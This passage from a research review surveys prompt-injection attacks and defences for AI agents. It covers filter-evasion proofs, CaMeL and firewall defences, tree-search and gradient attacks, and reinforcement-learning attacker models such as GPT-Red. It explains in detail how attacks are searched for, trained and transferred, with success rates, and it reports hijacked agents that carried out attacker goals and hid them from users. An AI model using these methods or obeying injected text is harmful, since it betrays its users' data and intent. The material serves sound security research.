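This is the remainder after squaring *r* a total of *t* times in a row and dividing by *n*, the product of two large primes, *p* and *q*. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. Knowing them makes it possible to first replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which is much smaller.

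With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, which is 7 × 11, the slow route takes ten squarings and gives 16. The shortcut divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 6 × 10, which leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. In a real puzzle, *n* is too large to factor and *t* may be in the billions.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in a prompt that resembles harmless ones. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not. Without the solution, the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, so it can block such prompts only by blocking harmless ones at about the same rate.

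The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe, and that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide something in. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. Finally, the model must look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds in them, which nobody would expect of an ordinary chatbot. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts in which thieves stole more than $60 million.

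Another of their theorems covers output filters, including ones with more computing power than the model. It applies when harm is hard to recognise from the text, and they acknowledge that output filtering is easy when the harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore barely relevant to plain racial abuse, which most readers recognise at once. It is more relevant to disguised stolen data, or to the researchers' example of a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

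A filter can still stop most of the attacks people actually use. A provider could also run a filter as powerful as the model, but would then need some assurance that the filter itself behaves well. The proof for input filters does not cover the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system, because the probe has access to the model's internal activity, including any work the model has already done on a hidden request.

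### Limiting what a deceived model can do

To protect private data, a developer can instead assume that some injections will deceive the model, and design the system to limit the damage. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. One model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The other extracts information from untrusted material such as emails, but cannot change the plan or use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

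If an employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the program fetches them, has the second model summarise them and displays the result. The program contains no step for sending email, and a hidden instruction in a message cannot add one.

An injection might still corrupt information that the plan uses. For example, if the employee asks the assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's message, an injection might make the second model return the attacker's address instead. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels before every tool call, so it can refuse to send a confidential report to an address from an untrusted source.

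This protection doesn't depend on recognising attack text. Nasr and colleagues didn't test CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of their chosen scenarios. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

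CaMeL cannot stop an injection from falsifying the summary or filling it with abuse, since that changes neither the plan nor the destination of any data. It is also poorly suited to tasks in which the data determines the next step, such as working through an emailed to-do list. Companies that use it must write security policies for their own tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python, the language in which the plans are written, make it hard to verify in advance where information will go.

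Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o completed 53.6% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 83.0% with no defence. They took the CaMeL figure from published results because they couldn't fully reproduce them, so the comparison is rough, but a difference of 29 percentage points is more than modest. Some researchers openly accept a loss of usefulness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison drew attention to, proposes designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

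Google chose a less restrictive combination for Gemini in Workspace, its suite of email and office programs, and described it in June 2025. Classifiers check emails and files for injections, and reminders in the prompt tell the model to keep to the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links, blocks images from outside servers and asks the user to confirm risky actions. The classifiers and reminders resemble defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Blocking images and asking for confirmation work however the attacker words the injection, although people who see many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading them.

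### Simple firewalls or weak benchmarks?

CaMeL's overhead makes simpler defences attractive. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used language models as "firewalls" between an agent and its tools. The Sanitizer removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs, and the Minimizer strips tool inputs of private data that the user's task doesn't require. These are their AgentDojo results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed during attack | Attack success |
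|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |
| CaMeL (published results) | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

On these figures, a single extra language model is as secure as CaMeL and much more useful. Adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer only reduces the number of tasks completed, because the Minimizer sometimes removes information that a task needs.

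Bhagwatkar and colleagues also conclude that a benchmark this easy to beat is too weak. They found software bugs and flawed measures of success in several popular benchmarks. On Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks still counted as successes with the Sanitizer, partly because the benchmark counts any use of certain tools as a success, even when the tool does nothing harmful. The researchers corrected some of these flaws and built a stronger test. In its final stage, a language model adapts its attacks to the defence. They report that the test exposed failures that fixed attacks had missed.

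In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach, using a small model trained for the purpose. DataFilter receives the user's request along with the untrusted text, so it can delete an injected command but keep a harmless instruction, such as an item on a to-do list. Across three benchmarks, it reduced average attack success from over 40% to about 2%, while reducing usefulness by about 1%. They did not test it against optimised attacks such as variants of GCG, which they consider harder to mount on commercial models. They accept that the most sophisticated attacks may get through.

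The adaptive tests support the view that the benchmarks are too weak. AgentDojo's fixed template also had a 0% success rate against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 89% of cases. The Sanitizer and DataFilter also process the attacker's text, so they could fail in the same way. A company can reasonably use either to stop copied attacks, but a near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo is not a good reason to give an agent access to more private data.

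## Gradient search and language-model search compared on AI agents, 2026

The search that broke many defences in 2025 used a language model to rewrite failed injections. In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues compared such a method with GCG, the gradient search that had overridden chatbots' refusals in 2023. They adapted both to hijack AI agents that had no added defences. On a small open model, the language-model search succeeded about twice as often as GCG and took less time, although it had only black-box access. On GPT-5, then a leading commercial model, both methods did far worse.

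### How tree search works

The language-model method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), builds on PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a jailbreak, the target replies and a judge scores the reply. The attacker model then uses the reply and score to revise its attempt. Its jailbreaks are readable, unlike GCG's.

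PAIR needs far fewer queries than GCG. On the open model Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of harmful requests, averaging 10 queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56% and used about 256,000 queries per request. On average, a successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents. But PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

In *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), the attacker model writes several variations of each attempt, because a single line of revisions can get stuck on a poor idea. A second model, the evaluator, discards variations that have strayed from the original request, then scores the target's replies to the rest. The attacker model varies only the highest-scoring attempts in the next round.

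On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 harmful requests, using an average of 22.5 queries to the target. Success fell to 48% when the attacker model wrote only one variation at a time. Without the check for prompts that strayed from the request, success was 72%, and the search needed more than twice as many queries. Llama Guard, a filter that replaced harmful replies with refusals, reduced TAP's success on GPT-4 only from 90% to 84%.

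GCG did beat TAP on Llama 2, succeeding on 54% of the requests while TAP succeeded on 4%. Both figures are for jailbreaks, which only have to make the model produce a certain kind of text. An injection against an agent has to make it use the right tool with the right details, such as the recipient and amount of a payment.

### Attacks on one known task and on many

Hofer and colleagues tested two versions of each method. In a single-task injection, the attacker knows the user's request and what the agent will find, including file names and addresses, and can fit the text to them. In a universal attack, the attacker doesn't know the user's task and looks for one wording that works across many tasks and with different goals. In 2023, "universal" described a string that worked with many harmful requests. Here it also means that the string works whatever the user has asked the agent to do.

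The universal version is closer to most real attacks, since someone who emails a stranger's assistant rarely knows what its owner will ask. Hofer and colleagues still gave this attacker considerable advantages. They assumed that the attacker knows how the agent is built and which tools it has, and they let the attacker model see the agent's replies and tool calls during the search. An outsider wouldn't see these in a victim's account, but could practise on an account of their own.

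### The experiment

The tests ran in AgentDojo, the set of simulated accounts used in the earlier banking tests. The researchers chose five ordinary user tasks and four attacker goals from each of its four domains (office work, banking, travel and Slack) and combined them within each domain to make 80 task pairs. They ran each single-task search four times per pair, from different random starting points, and tried each resulting injection six times, which gave 24 trials per pair and 1,920 in all. For the universal attacks, they ran each search four times in total and tried every resulting wording six times on every pair.

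The 18 training pairs used to develop the universal wordings came from the office, banking and Slack domains. Travel was left out to test whether the wordings would work in an unfamiliar domain.

AgentDojo used code to check whether each attack had succeeded, so an attack counted as a failure if the agent promised to send the attacker money but never sent it.

The main targets were GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. In the main TAP tests, GPT-5 was also the attacker model, and GPT-5-mini was the evaluator. The researchers could not run GCG on GPT-5 because its internals are private, so they attacked it with strings computed on open models.

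| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 | GPT-5 task pairs breached at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | under 1% (copied strings) | |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% (copied strings) | |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% | about 14% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 30% |

On Qwen3-4B, stating the attacker's goal as a plain instruction, without any search, worked about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in banking, but almost never in office work or travel. The average was roughly 11%, so GCG about doubled that rate and TAP quadrupled it. Slack was the easiest domain to attack, as it had been in AgentDojo's original tests, and single-task TAP succeeded there about 67% of the time.

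The universal attacks did as well as the single-task ones, although an attack optimized for one task might be expected to work better on it. Hofer and colleagues suggest that training on varied tasks keeps the search from settling on a wording that is only slightly better than close variants. The shared GCG string of 2023 had a similar advantage on Llama 2.

GPT-5 often avoided an attack by asking the user a question before acting. It also mostly ignored injections written as orders from someone in authority, although these often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. The injections that worked on GPT-5 tended to look like a normal part of the document it was reading or a step the user's task required. A filter for commanding language could catch many of the attacks that worked on Qwen3-4B but would probably miss most of those that worked on GPT-5.

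### Why 5% of trials can breach 30% of tasks

The 4.7% figure for universal TAP on GPT-5 is the share of all 1,920 trials that succeeded, or about 90 trials. The 30% figure is the share of task pairs with at least one successful trial, or 24 of the 80. On average, nearly four of the 24 trials succeeded for each of those pairs.

If every trial had had the same independent 4.7% chance, the attack would have breached about 68% of the pairs at least once:

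1 − (1 − 0.047)²⁴ ≈ 0.68

The actual figure is less than half of that because the successes were concentrated in certain pairs. Single-task TAP's successes were even more concentrated, with about 86 in about 11 pairs, or roughly eight per breached pair. An attacker who needs one particular task to go wrong might therefore prefer the single-task version. The universal version might suit an attacker who only needs to breach any one of a company's assistants.

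Universal TAP never succeeded on GPT-5 in the travel domain, so all 24 breached pairs must have come from the other three domains, where they make up 40% of the 60 pairs. Success in those domains was no lower on new combinations of tasks than on the training pairs, so the wordings were fitted to the domains rather than to individual tasks. But on Qwen3-4B, the wordings worked almost as well in travel as elsewhere. The two models' average in travel, about 21%, is therefore far from the rate for either model.

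The public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) produced a similar gap between the two measures. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user. Only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but participants breached it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. On every model, the number of successes kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

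A company can use the share of successful trials to estimate how often a casual attacker will get through. The share of tasks breached is more useful for judging what a persistent attacker could eventually reach, but it rises with the number of trials. A figure based on 24 trials therefore can't be compared directly with one based on up to 800, as in the 2025 tests of published defences.

### Random changes did as well as gradients

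Hofer and colleagues tested how much gradients contribute to GCG by replacing its shortlist of word changes with random choices and leaving everything else the same. On Qwen3-4B, in the office and Slack domains, the random version succeeded in about 33% of trials and the gradient version in about 25%. The random version breached about 67% of task pairs at least once, compared with 50% for the gradient version.

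The researchers treat gradient-guided and random word swaps in GCG as comparable because, in their view, the effect of a swap is too irregular for the gradient to guide the search well. Most of GCG's success in these tests therefore seems to come from trying many changes and keeping the best. Even with random swaps, GCG is not a black-box attack, because it still scores each change by the exact probabilities the model gives to a response opening that agrees to the request.

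Aiming for a reply that opens with agreement may be another weakness, since an agent can agree to the attacker's goal and then choose the wrong tool or enter the wrong address. The researchers also tried aiming for the exact tool command, but this worked less well because a command is long and one wrong character can break it.

### A stronger attacker model

Hofer and colleagues repeated all the TAP tests with GPT-5-mini as the attacker model.

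| Target and type of attack | Success with GPT-5-mini as attacker | Success with GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, single-task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, universal | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, single-task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, universal | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger attacker model moderately improved single-task attacks, but it made universal attacks succeed about four times as often on Qwen3-4B and nearly 12 times as often on GPT-5. A universal search has to find an approach that works in many situations rather than just one, and GPT-5-mini tended to settle on wordings that worked in only a few.

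An attack method's measured success can go out of date even if neither the method nor the target changes, because a better attacker model may become available. A deployed assistant can become easier to attack for the same reason. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. They found that more capable models were better at jailbreaking others, and that success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

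Safety training sometimes stopped the attacker model from helping. In an early version of the tests with GPT-5-mini, about 47% of the searches' final outputs were refusals or empty. In some cases, the model wrote an injection in the correct format but included a warning to the target that the injection was malicious. After the researchers changed the attacker model's instructions and the scoring, the share fell to about 23%. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini.

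Refusals of this kind make attacks harder for someone who relies on a commercial model. They offer little protection against an attacker who runs an open model with its refusal training removed, although such a model may be less capable and therefore worse at finding universal attacks.

### An evaluator that reported false successes

TAP's evaluator never missed a successful attack, but it counted many failed attacks as successes. Only 52.3% of the successes it reported on Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29.4% of those on GPT-5. The evaluator judged only from the agent's first response whether the agent appeared to intend to carry out the attacker's goal. Agents often failed later, when they tried to carry it out.

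The evaluator's overall accuracy was higher on GPT-5 (85.9%) than on Qwen3-4B (53.1%), although it looks worse on GPT-5 by the other measure. The reason can be worked out from the published percentages.

| Out of 100 attempts | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes, reported as successes | 51 | 6 |
| Failures, reported as successes | 47 | 14 |
| Failures, reported as failures | 2 | 80 |

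On Qwen3-4B, the evaluator approved almost everything. On GPT-5, it recognised about 85% of the failures, but there were so many of them that the remaining 15% still outnumbered the real successes. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general rule. If *s* is the share of attempts that really succeed, *d* the chance that the judge reports a real success, and *f* the chance that it reports a failure as a success, then

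share of reported successes that are real = *sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

With *s* = 0.06, *d* = 1 and *f* = 0.15, this gives about 0.30, close to the measured 29.4%. If a safer model reduced *s* to 0.01 and the judge stayed the same, only about 6% of the reported successes would be real. Automated testing therefore needs a better judge as the target becomes harder to attack. *Agentic Security* describes a test that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase.

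The evaluator's errors didn't inflate the success rates that Hofer and colleagues report, because AgentDojo's code checked whether each attack succeeded. The errors did affect the search, which could stop at an injection that didn't work or use its remaining attempts to refine one. A more accurate evaluator might therefore make TAP considerably more dangerous.

For jailbreaks, there is usually no account to inspect, so the judge's errors directly affect the results. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 replies. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority most often, 88% of the time, but it labeled 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. Llama Guard mislabeled only 7% of the harmless replies but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard for their main tests because they preferred to understate PAIR's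 success. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) warns that reported success rates can vary substantially with the evaluator, which makes it risky to compare rates from studies that used different evaluators.

### The cost of a search

An average search took the following time, with GCG running on a single H200, a powerful data-centre processor.

| Method | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 0.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
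| GCG | 1.5 hours | 21.9 hours |

Universal GCG is slow because it tests its changes on all 18 training pairs. TAP also incurs fees for the commercial models that write and score the attacks.

A universal search takes longer than a single-task search, but the attacker can reuse the result. At these average times, the four universal TAP runs would take about 10 hours in total, and the 320 single-task runs about 192 hours. On GPT-5, the universal attack breached about twice as many task pairs in roughly a twentieth of the search time.

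Hofer and colleagues think an attacker may gain more from starting several new searches than from prolonging one. A test that runs only one search per task can therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

### Transfer between models

Hofer and colleagues tested whether GCG strings computed on Qwen3-4B transfer to seven other models. They used 20 task pairs on which the strings had worked at least sometimes, so the success rates on Qwen3-4B itself are higher here than in the main results.

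| Target | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect on a Qwen model with almost 60 times as many parameters but mostly failed on models outside the Qwen family, so differences in design and training seem to matter more than size. A company that builds its assistant on a large open model should therefore assume that attackers can test their attacks on a smaller model from the same family.

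These results cover only GCG's strings. Readable attacks may transfer better, because they depend less on how one model responds to odd combinations of tokens. In the 2023 jailbreak tests by Chao and colleagues, 27% of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's.

The competition provides more recent evidence about readable attacks, though people wrote them. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful injections on all the models. Of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. By contrast, the 44 injections that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, which may have raised these rates somewhat.

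A family of nearly identical injections from one participant worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single discovery can therefore be very useful to an attacker, and also to a developer who learns of it in time.

This pattern makes query limits and bans more useful than they would be if attacks transferred freely. Practising on a weak open model is poor preparation for attacking a strong commercial one, so an attacker has to practise on strong models, where a provider can notice a long series of failed injections. But an injection perfected on one company's most resistant model is likely to work on several other companies' models, and those companies might see only the finished text.

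### How far the results apply

The open models in the main tests had 4 billion parameters, making them far smaller than the models most companies would choose for an agent. The researchers also ran GCG on Google's Gemma3-4B, which resisted better than Qwen3-4B but was worse at ordinary tasks. It may have been safer partly because it was less able to carry out instructions. They couldn't run TAP on Gemma3-4B because no suitable software supported its use of tools, so the comparison between the two methods rests mainly on one small model.

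The 80 task pairs are less than a tenth of AgentDojo's combinations, and the transfer tests used strings from a single source model. Strings computed on several models together might transfer better, as they did in 2023. None of the agents had a filter or other added defence. A real product might be harder to attack because it has such defences, or easier because an outsider can put text in more places than AgentDojo allows.

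GPT-5 was a leading model when Hofer and colleagues tested it, but newer models have since replaced it, so the 4.7% and 30% figures can't be applied to current OpenAI models. OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini from its API on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 models instead. Attackers have also improved. *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker model that used reinforcement learning and had at least some success against every model it trained against.

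## Attack models trained by reinforcement learning, 2025 to 2026

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model on the results of its attacks, whereas tree search leaves the model unchanged from one search to the next. The model writes injections, software tries them on a target and rewards the ones that work, and training makes the model more likely to write similar text. DeepMind used this approach in 2022 to find questions that drew offensive replies. Since late 2025, researchers have used it to hijack AI agents, and OpenAI has used it to find weaknesses in its own products.

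### What a group of attempts can teach

Many recent attackers learn through a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The attacker model writes several injections for the same task. Each earns a reward of 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't. Software then scores each injection against the rest of its group:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

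The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes text with a positive score more likely and text with a negative score less likely. The scores for a group of four attempts are as follows.

| Attempts that succeed | Average reward | Score of each success | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
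| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | |

A single success alongside three failures gets a high score, so the attacker model moves strongly towards it. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all four succeed, but then the attacker has little left to learn. The software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

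If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, the chance that a group of *K* attempts contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ

With four attempts per group and a success rate of 25%, the attacker model can learn something from 68% of groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, it can learn from only about one group in 250. A target that blocks nearly all attacks therefore also leaves the attacker model with almost nothing to learn from.

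### Learning from rare successes

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker model trained with plain GRPO succeeded about 60% of the time on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, but almost never on commercial models or models with defences. Training on the small model first didn't help, because the attacker learned attacks that worked only on that model. The paper's method, RL-Hammer, trains the attacker on an easy target and a robust one at the same time. Some wordings that work on the easy target also work on the robust one, and those earn the largest reward.

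Wen and colleagues tested RL-Hammer on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect injections. It succeeded in 98% of cases against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5, while none of the simpler attacks exceeded 3% on GPT-4o or worked at all on GPT-5. They state that RL-Hammer reached at least 80% on every target, but their results show 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4. The attackers were also quite specific to the models they were trained on. The one trained on GPT-4o succeeded in only 1% of cases against GPT-5.

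Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the attacker for variety, but it often raised its variety score by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text, without finding any new approach. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 had lost variety in a similar way.

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) introduced AutoInject, which gives the attack model a training signal even when every attempt fails. A second language model compares each new injection with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work, so a failed injection that came close can receive a higher reward than one that had little chance. Removing these comparisons lowered the success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 36.6% to 25.0% against GPT-5-nano, the harder target, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% against GPT-4.1-nano.

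Chen and colleagues report that AutoInject also beat tree search on the small open model Qwen3-4B, by 42.5% to 36.6%. This was the weaker version of tree search, which used GPT-5-mini as the attacker model. With GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues' tree search had reached 44.6%. AutoInject's result is still impressive because its attacker model has only 1.5 billion parameters, although AutoInject also relied on GPT-4o-mini for the comparisons.

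AutoInject can also reward the attack model when the agent finishes the user's own task. During these attacks, GPT-5-nano completed 90% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 80% when it was not under attack, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not notice the attack. Chen and colleagues also happened to find that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before it acted, which AgentDojo isn't built to handle. They suggest that training models to seek confirmation before sensitive actions may be an effective defence.

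*PISmith*, by Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), deals with two other ways training can fail. An attacker model may copy its few successes so closely that its attempts become alike and it stops finding new attacks. Or successes may be so rare that the many failures outweigh them. PISmith encourages variety when attempts become too similar and gives successes extra weight while they are rare. The researchers used it to test eight defences on 13 benchmarks and found none that both resisted the attacks and left the model as useful as before.

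Trained attackers can also change which defence looks best. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to ignore injections. One teaches the model to give the same output with and without the injection, and the other teaches it to keep the same internal activity just before it replies. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the fixed attacks in one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against the output method and 29.6% against the internal method. Attackers trained against each defended model succeeded 57.4% of the time against the output method and 37.0% against the internal method.

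### Training on progressively harder targets

By September 2026, the leading models had become too robust for these methods. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, tried RL-Hammer and PISmith on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and both methods had a 0% success rate. Both had done well against GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent, where PISmith succeeded 95% of the time and RL-Hammer 86%, compared with 11% for plain GRPO. PISmith gives extra weight to successful attacks, which can't help when no attack succeeds, as happened with the GPT-5.6 models.

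The researchers kept PISmith's training method but trained one attacker, starting from a small open model, against a series of increasingly robust targets. Before each new stage, they checked that the attacker already succeeded occasionally against the next target. Ordering the targets from weak to strong was not enough without this. When the gap between targets was too large in one series, the resulting attacker breached only 1.4% of test cases on GPT-5.6-Luna within ten attempts.

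The results come from AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 test cases in which agents shop, work on the programming site GitHub and handle everyday tasks. The attacker wrote ten injections for each case.

| Target | RL-Hammer and PISmith | New method, single attempts (ASR@1) | New method, within ten attempts (ASR@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0% | 18.3% | 45.0% |

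If every attempt on GPT-5.6-Terra had had the same independent 18.3% chance, ten attempts would have breached about 87% of the cases:

1 − (1 − 0.183)¹⁰ ≈ 0.87

The measured figure is barely half that, so the successes must be concentrated in some of the test cases. About 1,025 of the 5,600 attempts succeeded, all in 252 of the 560 test cases, where roughly four attempts in ten worked.

Differences between the three domains explain only part of this. Single attempts succeeded 29.2% of the time in GitHub tasks and 7.9% in shopping. But even within shopping, the attacker would have breached about 56% of the cases if its attempts had been independent, and it breached only 31.7%. Some combinations of task and goal seem to be much safer than others, although an attacker might still breach the safer ones with more attempts or a different approach.

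The attacker trained only on the GitHub tasks, so its results in the other two domains better indicate how it would perform on unfamiliar tasks. On GPT-5.6-Terra, it breached 45.0% of the everyday cases and 31.7% of the shopping cases. On AgentDojo, which was not used in training, it breached 29.9% of cases overall and 91.4% in the Slack workspace, again the easiest setting to attack. Neither a fixed injection nor the same attacker model before training ever succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra there.

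### Transfer to models outside the training

Yin and colleagues then tried the attacker on six models it had never trained on.

| Target | Cases breached within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with a training-based defence | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.8% |

The untrained attacker model breached 0.2% of cases on Muse Spark 1.2 and none on the other five models. The trained attacker transferred much better than the GCG strings tested by Hofer and colleagues, which mostly failed outside the Qwen family. One likely reason is that the trained attacker writes a new injection for each task, whereas a GCG string stays the same.

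This kind of transfer makes query limits and bans less useful, since Meta would have seen none of the failed injections from the training on OpenAI's models. Continued training on Muse Spark 1.2 raised the share of cases breached on that model to 82.3%. The resulting attacker breached 73.9% of cases on the newer Muse Spark 1.3 without further training, although Meta had reported that this version was more resistant to prompt injection.

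In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) ran the released version of the attacker on AgentDojo to compare it with their own attack method. With up to 100 attempts per scenario, it breached 84.1% of scenarios on the open model Qwen3.6-35B but only five of 97 on Claude Haiku 5.5. A single fixed injection had already breached four of the 97. None of the four adaptive attackers they tested breached more than six, though none was trained by reinforcement learning against Claude Haiku 5.5 itself.

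In the same study, nearly all the trained attacker's successes on the Qwen model relied on a few kinds of persuasion, which limits the attacker's value for training a defence.

### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

Developers can also train attackers, and they have more access to their own models than outsiders do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker for Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type on the user's behalf. Before settling on an injection, the attacker model could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show users the full reasoning, so its attacker learned more from each failure than an outside attacker could.

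OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the most harmful attacks take many steps, and their success or failure is clear only at the end. Most earlier automated testing had checked for a forbidden phrase or a single wrong tool call. OpenAI reports that this attacker could get the browser agent to carry out harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

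OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent on attacks that had worked and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. The announcement doesn't include success rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't need an account, and to avoid broad instructions such as to deal with all their email.

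### How self-play trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, learned through self-play, in which an attacker model and the models defending against it train at the same time. In each round, software picks a task, such as browsing the web or writing code, and a place where an outsider could put text, such as the body of an email. The attacker tests drafts on a defender and submits one. The software first checks that the attack stays within the limits a real outsider would face, since an attacker that could rewrite the whole conversation would learn nothing useful. It then runs the defender on the submitted text and rewards both sides.

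The attacker earns a reward if its injection achieves its goal. The defender earns one only if it ignores the injection and finishes the user's task. If ignoring injections were enough, the defender could earn the full reward by refusing to read any email, which would make it useless as an assistant. OpenAI later trained GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red's help, checked it for excessive refusals, and reported that its normal abilities were unaffected.

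Self-play also helps with groups in which every attempt fails. The defenders become more robust as the attacker improves, so nobody has to choose a series of increasingly hard targets. *GPT-Red* describes a smaller experiment in which the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another.

When trained against only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that it had to probe each one. Many attacks from an early version failed when the researchers replayed them on defenders other than the intended one, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent main models. OpenAI uses GPT-Red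 only internally.

### GPT-Red and human testers

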